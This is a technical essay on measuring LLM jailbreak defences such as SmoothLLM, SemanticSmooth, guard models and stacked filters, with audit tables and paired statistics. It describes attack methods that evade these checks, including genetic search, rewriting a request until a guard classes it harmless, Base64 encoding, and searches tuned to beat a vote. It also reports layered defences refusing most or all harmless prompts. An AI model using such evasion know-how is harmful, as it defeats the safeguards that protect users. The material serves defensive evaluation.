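Running only the first and last arms would show that the defence cut harmful answers from 40.9% to 22.1%. The other two arms show that the edits account for 15.9 points of this fall and the vote over edited copies for 2.9. On the fluent attacks, the defence raised the failure rate from 40% to 73.3%. The edits raised those prompts' chance of failure above the voting threshold, and the vote then raised it further. A vote over unedited prompts would have lowered the failure rate to 26.7%.

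The plain arms need fresh replies even for prompts that are known to work. An attack prompt often enters a test set because it succeeded once. If its failure rate is 0.5, it will succeed on about half of later tries even without a defence. A tester who recorded the undefended rate as 100% would wrongly credit the defence with the drop to 50%.

### Counting changes in both directions

Since the arms share their prompts, the tester can compare two arms prompt by prompt. Only the prompts whose outcomes differ help show which arm is safer. McNemar's test calculates how often a fair coin would split those prompts at least as unevenly.

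Alotaibi and Ahmed used this test to compare separate attacks on Vicuna with and without their four-copy vote. In 43 of 300 pairs of attempts, the attack succeeded only without the vote, and in 15 it succeeded only with the vote (p = 0.0003). The pairs came from three runs on the same 100 harmful behaviours, so they were not fully independent, and the p-value probably overstates the evidence a little. Reporting both counts matters as much as reporting the p-value, because a net gain of 28 could also come from a vote that stopped 28 attacks and let no new ones through. An operator might prefer that defence to one that let 15 new attacks through.

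Small tests often miss moderate effects. If 20% of prompts change outcome between two arms, a tester needs about 625 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, and about 155 for a difference of ten. With 100 prompts, a common size for these tests, the difference has to be about 12 points for the same chance of detection.

Vote counts hold more information than final verdicts. For each prompt, the tester can set the number of harmful answers among the N plain replies beside the number among the N perturbed copies:

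| | Most perturbed copies refused | Most perturbed copies answered |
|---|---|---|
| Most plain replies refused | The refusal held | The edits broke the refusal |
| Most plain replies answered | The edits stopped the attack | The attack survived |

The counts also show how close each prompt is to the threshold. If the edits strengthened refusals, harmful answers should be rarer among replies to the perturbed copies than among replies to the original prompt. If the counts stay about the same and only the final verdicts become steadier, the vote alone is steadying them and the model is no more inclined to refuse.

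### The 2026 audit of six open-weight models

In an August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues compared a single reply to the unaltered prompt with a vote over replies to perturbed copies. They collected 100 fluent attack prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open-weight models. A guard model graded the replies, and three people checked a subset of its labels. SmoothLLM used ten copies with 10% of the characters swapped, SemanticSmooth used seven rewrites, and self-denoised smoothing used seven copies with 30% of the tokens masked and refilled.

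| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | SemanticSmooth | Self-denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 16.00% | 10.66% |

The audit is good evidence that these defences don't dependably protect against fluent attacks, but weaker evidence that they do harm. SmoothLLM's higher mean comes from 91 successful attacks out of 600, compared with 80 without a defence. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. For SemanticSmooth, the probability is about 14%.

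Pratap and colleagues stress that attack success rose in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, which include two defences that don't use voting. Seven of those 11 involve models that refused every prompt undefended, so their attack success could only stay the same or rise. Among the ten combinations with Phi-4 or Granite, attack success rose in four and fell in six.

A perplexity filter, one of the defences without a vote, serves as a control. It blocks prompts whose wording is statistically unlikely and passes the rest on unchanged, so it cannot make a model answer more attacks. Yet in the audit, the share of attacks that Gemma 4 answered rose from 0% to 5% with the filter on. Random sampling, grading errors or some other difference between the runs must explain this rise. SmoothLLM's rise on DeepSeek-R1 was smaller, so it could have the same explanation.

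The 14-point rise on Phi-4 is too large to dismiss so easily. Pratap and colleagues give it a p-value of about 0.03 but did not correct for the 30 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, would require a p-value below 0.0017. Phi-4 got worse under all three perturb-and-vote defences, but these results are not independent evidence because they share the same 24% baseline, measured with a single reply per prompt. If that baseline was low by luck, all three defences would look harmful.

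Their test was also unpaired, although every arm used the same prompts. If SmoothLLM broke 14 refusals on Phi-4 and stopped no attacks, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.0001. If it broke 38 refusals and stopped all 24 attacks that had worked, the p-value would be about 0.10. Both would produce the rise from 24% to 38%, so the prompt-by-prompt results could make the evidence much stronger or somewhat weaker.

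The vote alone is unlikely to explain the rise. If ties lead to a refusal, as in SmoothLLM's published rule, a ten-copy vote can multiply a prompt's failure rate, p(x), by at most 1.23, when p(x) is near 0.75. Voting over unedited prompts should therefore raise a 24% failure rate to at most 29.5%. The rest of the rise would have to come from the edits, chance or grading errors. Testing one edited copy of each prompt, without a vote, would show how much the edits contributed.

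Self-denoised smoothing produced the clearest change under any of the three voting defences. It halved Granite's rate from 56% to 28%, an improvement that remains statistically significant after correction for 30 comparisons. However, 43 of the 600 runs with this defence across all models ended in errors, and the reported rates exclude those runs.

SemanticSmooth's votes on a given prompt tended to be all safe or all harmful. Pratap and colleagues had predicted this before looking at the data, reasoning that a rewrite that keeps a prompt's meaning also keeps a fluent attack. With votes this uniform, the error correlation is close to 1, so voting can contribute little to SemanticSmooth's higher rates on Phi-4 and Granite. The rewrites themselves may have caused the higher rates, but the difference on each model could also easily be due to chance.

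### The same prompts with and without the vote

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran automated attacks against the undefended model and against the four-copy vote, then scored each resulting set of 100 prompts on both systems:

| Model | Prompts found by attacking | Undefended | Four-copy vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | The undefended model | 76% | 54% |
| Vicuna | The vote | 74% | 60% |
| Llama 2 | The undefended model | 15% | 17% |
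| Llama 2 | The vote | 42% | 53% |

The 22-point fall on Vicuna is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two sets of successes overlapped as little as possible, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.01. The model's replies involved no random sampling, so the improvement must have started with the edits.

On Vicuna, the vote also let through some attacks that the undefended model had resisted. Alotaibi and Ahmed scored the model with and without the vote on 800 prompts, including those found by attacking other safeguards. The vote reduced the attack success rate from 73.5% to 57.0%, and the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.440. These figures imply that the vote stopped about 176 attacks and let through about 44 new ones. Some of the 44 are probably grading errors, because two graders agreed on only 66% of a sample of replies from this experiment.

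On Llama 2, the vote showed no benefit. Of the prompts found by attacking the undefended model, 11 succeeded only against the vote and 9 only without it. Of those found by attacking the vote, 23 succeeded only against the vote and 12 only without it. The combined split is 34 to 21, and a fair coin would produce one at least that uneven about one time in ten. The vote may have made Llama 2 less safe, but 200 prompts were not enough to establish that.

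Comparing separate attacks makes the vote look much more harmful on Llama 2 than the same-prompt scores do. The attack on the undefended model succeeded 15% of the time, and the attack on the vote succeeded 50% of the time. Most of that gap comes from the prompts, since those found by attacking the vote also succeeded 42% of the time against the undefended model. The search against the vote started from the earlier prompts and improved them, so it had more time to find strong ones. On Vicuna, comparing separate attacks made the vote's benefit look smaller, at 9 points instead of the 14 and 22 from the same-prompt scores.

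### How edits could break a refusal

Perturb-and-vote relies on edits disrupting an attack more than they disrupt the model's refusal. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that when a model's refusals are fragile, edits can disrupt the refusal more, so that most of the edited copies get harmful answers. In the separate attacks, Llama 2 refused 70 of 100 prompts without the vote and 4 with it. The undefended model had refused 32 of the 37 behaviours on which only the attack against the vote succeeded. These counts fit the explanation, but stronger prompts in the attack against the vote would also produce them.

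Selection could also explain why prompts found by attacking the vote did better against the vote. The search kept prompts that worked on perturbed copies, so they should do relatively well on such copies even if edits usually do no harm. Prompts found by attacking the undefended model have the opposite bias, and the two systems performed almost equally on them. A fair test of the mechanism needs prompts that neither system helped to select, such as plain harmful requests or handwritten attacks. On Vicuna, harmful answers to plain requests fell from 7% to 3% with the vote, which is some evidence against the mechanism.

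Pratap and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Phi-4. Random characters leave the meaning of a fluent attack intact but make it look unlike the prompts the model was trained to refuse. A model with strong safety training still refuses, but one that was already close to complying does so. This doesn't explain the results for SemanticSmooth, whose rewrites are fluent. There, they suggest that paraphrasing sometimes produces wording the model has not learned to refuse. If Phi-4's increases are real, they may have two causes.

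*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) provides broader evidence that random edits can weaken refusals. Vega, Huang and colleagues tested 17 models on 450 harmful requests, comparing replies to 25 randomly edited versions of each request with a single reply to the original. The largest increases in attack success on Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 ranged from 11 to 21 percentage points. Editing scattered characters weakened refusals more than inserting strings did, and larger models tended to be safer. The edits sometimes still produced more successes than 25 sampled replies to the unedited request, so random sampling does not explain all of the effect.

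That study counted a request as a success if the share of harmful answers exceeded a low threshold. If 5 of the 25 edited versions got harmful answers, an attacker who could retry would soon get one, but a majority vote would still refuse. The results are therefore evidence that edits can raise p(x) above zero, but they don't show how often edits raise it above one half, where a majority vote would fail.

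Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) found in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success rates* that small changes to a prompt could make models either more or less susceptible to attack. The effect can also depend on the attack. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM reduced the success rates of two attacks but raised the success rate of a third from 92% to between 96% and 100%.

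The fragile-refusal explanation makes several predictions that a tester could check:

- On the same prompts, one perturbed copy should get more harmful answers than one plain reply, averaged over many draws. This is the most direct test, and it involves no vote.
- The gap should widen as the edits get heavier, at least on models near the point of giving in. Pratap and colleagues make this prediction themselves. Heavy edits also produce confused replies, so the grader must look for harmful content instead of missing refusal phrases.
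- Correcting the random typos before sending each copy should bring the refusals back. If it doesn't, the odd characters were not the cause.
- On prompts where only the defended model fails, the vote counts should show harmful answers from most copies. If most copies refused and the user still received a harmful answer, the fault lies in the grader or in the choice of reply.

A tester could also make the defence refuse whenever the model refuses the unedited prompt. If that removes the extra failures, the defence was overruling good refusals, but the tester can't tell from this result whether the edits or the vote was responsible.

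### Adaptive attacks

The audit used public prompts written without these defences in mind. An attacker who knows about the vote can look for prompts that still work after editing, so results on public prompts are weak evidence of how well a defence holds up against a determined attacker.

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than an ordinary suffix attack. The suffix search needs gradients, which random character edits and a vote don't provide, so they searched for suffixes against a stand-in that does, then tried the results on SmoothLLM with ten copies of the prompt. The stand-in perturbs the tokens of the suffix, while SmoothLLM perturbs the characters of the whole prompt. The attack may have failed because SmoothLLM is robust to suffixes, or because the stand-in was a poor match. Checking whether the suffixes work against the stand-in would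 be useful, because if they don't, the search was too weak to test SmoothLLM.

Robey and colleagues also prove that the suffix search cannot attack SmoothLLM directly, because the search needs a gradient and the defence has none. Attacks that need only the model's replies can still adapt to the defence. Lin and colleagues ran one such attack directly against each defended model. The table compares its results with those of prompts prepared against the undefended model, and uses the uniform version of SemanticSmooth.

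| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM, fixed | SmoothLLM, adaptive | SemanticSmooth, fixed | SemanticSmooth, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 52% | 60% | 42% | 48% |
| Llama 2 | 12% | 6% | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 24% | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 34% | 40% | 28% | 34% |

Adapting the attack to SmoothLLM raised its success rate on all four models, by 2 to 8 percentage points. Every percentage is even, which suggests that the test used 50 requests. If so, each increase amounts to one to four requests. Both defences still did better than no defence.

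Alotaibi and Ahmed's search was more closely adapted to the defence than this general attack, because it scored candidate prompts by how well they worked on perturbed copies. It succeeded 50% of the time on Llama 2, compared with 8% for Lin and colleagues' attack on SmoothLLM with the same model. The two studies used different requests, graders and numbers of copies, so the gap doesn't measure the value of adaptation, but it does show that calling an attack "adaptive" gives little indication of its strength. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran a much smaller search, in which a language model rewrote its own requests. It succeeded on Vicuna 19% of the time with the vote and 22% without it. A tester who ran only that attack might have credited the vote with stopping most attempts, although most also failed without it.

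An adaptive test should give the attacker the same search budget with and without the defence, then score both sets of prompts in all four arms. Scores in the plain arms show whether the attacker found stronger prompts or a weakness in the defence. The attacker should run the search several times independently, because results vary more against a randomised defence. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the correlation between repeated attacks on Vicuna was 0.42 with the vote and 0.62 without a defence.

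Each successful prompt also needs a retest with fresh copies. A prompt with p(x) = 0.3 gets past a nine-copy vote about 10% of the time, so an attacker who tries 20 such prompts has an 88% chance of at least one success. On a retest, a prompt with p(x) = 0.3 will usually fail, while one with p(x) = 0.9 will succeed almost every time.

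## Adding voters that fail differently

Sending more perturbed copies of a prompt to the same model can't stop a settled failure, because most of the copies get a harmful answer. Adding a different model or a separate safeguard might, if it refuses some of the prompts that the vote gets wrong and its vote carries enough weight. If nine of ten copies get harmful answers and a guard model adds one vote for refusal, the count is nine to two and the defence still answers. The operator therefore has to let the new voter block an answer by itself, or combine the results from each model's copies into one verdict and vote over the verdicts.

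### When two layers fail together

Suppose a harmful answer reaches the user only if it gets past two safeguards, or layers. If the layers fail on shares p₁ and p₂ of the harmful prompts and their errors have correlation ρ, both fail on a share

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the share for independent errors, and the second is what the correlation adds. Alotaibi and Ahmed apply this identity to safeguards, and Gorbett and colleagues apply it to pairs of models that accept the same false claim. This table assumes that each layer fails on 20% of harmful prompts and refuses 10% of harmless ones:

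| Correlation ρ | Harmful prompts that pass both layers | Share of one layer's failures that the other stops | Harmless prompts that at least one layer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a second layer still removes 40% of the failures. A low correlation helps on harmful prompts but hurts on harmless ones, because layers that make different mistakes refuse more prompts in total. The correlation can differ between the two sets of prompts, so an operator has to measure it on both.

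Unlike copies of one prompt, different layers can have negatively correlated errors. At ρ = −0.25, the two layers in the table would never fail together.

A low correlation doesn't always make up for a high failure rate. Suppose an operator wants to add a second layer to one that fails on 20% of harmful prompts. If the second layer fails on 10% and the correlation between their failures is 0.4, both would fail on 6.8% of harmful prompts. If it fails on 30% and the correlation is 0.1, both would fail on 7.8%.

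With three or more layers, the pairwise correlations no longer determine the result, as Kaniovski showed for jurors. If three layers each fail on 20% of prompts and every pair has a correlation of 0.25, all three could fail together on 0% to 8% of prompts.

### How far different models err together

Researchers have mostly measured shared errors on exam questions and judging tasks, so extending their results to refusals is an inference. Some figures apply to refusals better than others.

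*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where it would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

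This kind of agreement means little for a refusal vote because each prompt has only one wrong label. The important measure is how often models err on the same prompts.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated different models' errors are. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three collections, mostly by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the main collection, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item in 1,000. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

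One of the three tasks had only two labels, like a refusal vote. On that task, the correlation was 0.328, and the panel scored 88.7% while its best member scored 91.2%. Weighting the votes or estimating each judge's error rate closed at most 11% of the gap between the panels and independent judges. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct label, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

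Choosing models from different families lowers the correlation but may not reduce joint failures much. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models by training classifiers to read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing across families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is partly because some models that appeared only in cross-family pairs were less accurate, which offset the benefit of lower correlation.

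### When a panel loses to its best member

A vote among models of unequal accuracy can do worse than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's weak result to these shared errors.

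Unequal ability probably contributed too. The models' scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with an average of 74.6%, but their votes counted equally. The vote scored higher than 11 of the 15 models, but weaker models could outvote the strongest.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found the same problem in smaller groups. Across all 455 trios drawn from 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. But when the models were about equally good, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between answers from the same model. This is the closest published comparison between adding models and adding copies, and it slightly favours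 adding models.

Choosing the members carefully also produces small gains. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) repeatedly added the model whose answers gave the most new information. On true-or-false medical questions, five models chosen this way were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and about 16.9% for the single most accurate one.

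*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how differently 38 models write by testing how well their replies to open-ended prompts compress together. It then used this measure to choose diverse groups of five. Under a majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar ability, and 72.4 correct answers, compared with 71.6. About a third of the avoided errors became questions with no majority answer. Five votes on whether to refuse always produce a majority, so the gain of 0.8 correct answers is a better guide to the benefit for refusals than the drop in wrong answers. If one vote were enough to refuse, the relevant figure would be the number of questions that all five models get wrong, which fell by only 0.39 per 100.

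More models can't remove an error that they share. For equally accurate models with equal correlations, Turkmen and colleagues prove that the error rate of an unlimited panel tends to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √r),

where e is one model's error rate, Φ is the normal distribution function, and r is the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies to err, which is usually larger than the correlation between their votes. With e at 20% and r at 0.55, the average on their medical questions, the limit is 12.8%. Real panels can share more errors than this model implies. When Chen fitted it to 67 models' answers to mathematics problems, it predicted that all of them would fail on 2.1% of the problems. They all failed on 5.2%.

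### From answers to refusals

No voting rule can pick the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong, so Chen treats the share of such questions as a limit on what any vote can achieve. Votes on exam questions usually fall well short of this limit, because nothing identifies the one model that is right. A veto, which refuses if any voter refuses, reaches the limit on harmful prompts because it fails only when every voter answers, but it also produces more false refusals.

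The share of prompts on which every voter fails varies a lot between tasks, so it has to be measured on refusal tests. Chen gave a group of models the same 79 science questions in two formats. There were ten questions that every model got wrong when writing its own answers, but none that every model got wrong when choosing from a list of options.

Direct evidence on harmful replies is scarce but fairly encouraging. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 replies from seven open-weight models. At least one model replied harmfully to only 8.5% of the prompts, and all seven did so on 3.5% of those. A seven-model veto would therefore have failed on about 0.3% of the prompts.

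That figure probably overstates how differently the models fail. The total works out to one reply per model for each of 5,992 prompts, so an occasional failure looks like a difference between models, even though adding more copies of the same model would also have removed it. The prompts also came from public datasets, whereas an attacker would look for prompts that work on all seven models.

*DeflectBench* (2026) compared refusals directly, on requests to write fallacious arguments. The per-prompt refusal rates of Claude and GPT, the two models that refused most requests, had a correlation of 0.68. Every other pair of the four models had an absolute correlation below 0.13, but the other two models almost never refused. A model that almost never refuses adds very little as a voter, even if its correlation with the others is low.

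### Guard models as voters

A guard model differs from the main model more than a second chatbot does, because its developers train it to classify text rather than answer requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack on Vicuna used a genetic search that kept recombining the most successful prompts. Adding a guard model cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, a far larger drop than the four-copy vote achieved.

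The guard model did much worse against an attack in which a language model rewrites its own requests. This attack succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 22% without a defence. The attack tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts as the genetic search, so a larger search budget can't explain its success.

Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the genetic search surrounds the request with stock framing sentences, which the guard model classifies as a jailbreak, whereas the rewriting attack changes the request itself until the guard model classifies it as harmless.

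The effectiveness of other safeguards depends even more on the attack. A filter for statistically unlikely text blocked all 100 prompts with a noise-like suffix and none of 100 fluent ones. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, found that encoding a request, for example in Base64, hurt their performance more than any other attack tested. One of the better-balanced models, PolyGuard-8B, normally missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. Under the encoding attack, its F1 score for judging final replies was 29.9%, where 100% is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

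A guard model should receive the reply as well as the prompt. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, guard models trained to spot harmful exchanges scored up to 0.885 out of 1 with the reply included, and between 0.05 and 0.51 with the prompt alone.

### Attacking several layers at once

Alotaibi and Ahmed also combined their seven safeguards into a stack where any layer could stop an attack. The guard model stopped nearly every genetic attack by itself, so they tested the other six without it: two text filters, two classifiers applied to the model's activations, a cautionary system prompt, and the four-copy vote.

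They compared each stack with a prediction from separate attacks on its layers. The prediction was the share of harmful behaviours on which every layer had failed when attacked alone. The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna:

| Stack | Predicted from separate attacks | Best layer alone | Stack attacked as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Six layers, no guard model | 47.3% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
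| Two text filters | 65.3% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| Two activation classifiers | 67.3% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Activation classifier and cautious system prompt | 67.0% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Text filter and four-copy vote | 59.0% | 64.7% | 65.7% |

The vote was the best of the six layers. Adding the other five lowered the attack success rate by 7.4 points, compared with a predicted 17.4. Even that gain is uncertain, because with 300 attempts on each system, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. None of the four pairs of layers did better than its stronger layer alone. On Llama 2, the six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks, more than the 1.3% predicted for it and the 5.3% that its best layer let through alone.

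Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the layers. Luck in the separate attacks could also explain much of it, because the prediction counts a behaviour as stopped if any one of those attacks failed, even through bad luck.

The two-layer identity shows how large this effect can be. Two runs of the attack on undefended Vicuna each succeeded about 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62, so both succeeded on about 67% of behaviours. The same prediction method would count that 7-point difference as protection, although neither run faced a defence. The four pairs fell short by 6.7 to 8.7 points. The two text filters fell short by 7.0 points, although they had little opportunity to interact, since they blocked almost none of the fluent attacks and don't alter what the model generates.

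### What the extra layers cost harmless users

The seven-layer stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, while undefended Vicuna refused 8. Tested separately, the layers refused 60 different prompts in total, so combining them added 23 refusals that no single layer had caused. No attack search was involved, so the likely cause is interaction between the layers. For example, the cautious system prompt may make the model refuse more of the perturbed copies, and when most copies are refused, the vote makes the final response a refusal. On the OR-Bench prompts, the stack refused 398 of 400.

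The guard model alone refused 26 of the 100 harmless prompts and let through 9 of 300 attacks. The full stack let through 7. The other six layers therefore added 57 false refusals per 100 harmless prompts and let through only two fewer attacks, a difference that could easily be chance. The cautious system prompt by itself raised false refusals from 8% to 39% without lowering attack success.

On Llama 2, the seven-layer stack stopped all 300 attacks, but it also refused all 500 harmless prompts.

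### Choosing a further voter

The share of attacks a candidate voter blocks is a poor guide to its value. On Llama 2, one activation classifier blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A text filter blocked only 295, but many of those would otherwise have succeeded.

A better test is to run the candidate voter on harmful prompts that the current vote gets wrong both initially and on a retest. The failure rate with the candidate added is the current vote's failure rate multiplied by the share of its failures that the candidate also lets through, so there is no need to estimate a correlation.

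Suppose the vote consistently fails on 12% of harmful prompts. Adding a candidate voter that stops 90% of all harmful prompts but only 20% of the vote's failures would leave a failure rate of 9.6%. Adding one that stops only 70% of all harmful prompts but 60% of the vote's failures would leave 4.8%. With 60 failed prompts, the margin of error on the share of failures a candidate stops is about 13 percentage points, so distinguishing two similar candidates requires more failed prompts.

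Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a screen of this kind, testing every safeguard on 100 prompts produced by attacking the vote. The vote let through 60, one activation classifier 59, the cautious system prompt 61, and the guard model 1. The other three safeguards each let through 74, the same number as the undefended model. The guard model is clearly the best addition on this evidence, but the attacker wrote these prompts to beat the vote and had no reason to disguise them from a guard model.

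The operator should therefore attack the combined system next, with at least two kinds of attack that account for the new voter. The operator should also run the same attacks, with the same search budget, against the vote alone and the new voter alone. If the combination does no better than the new voter alone, the operator can drop the vote and save the compute its copies use. The combined system also needs its own test on harmless prompts, because adding up the layers' separate refusals can miss many of the refusals users will get.
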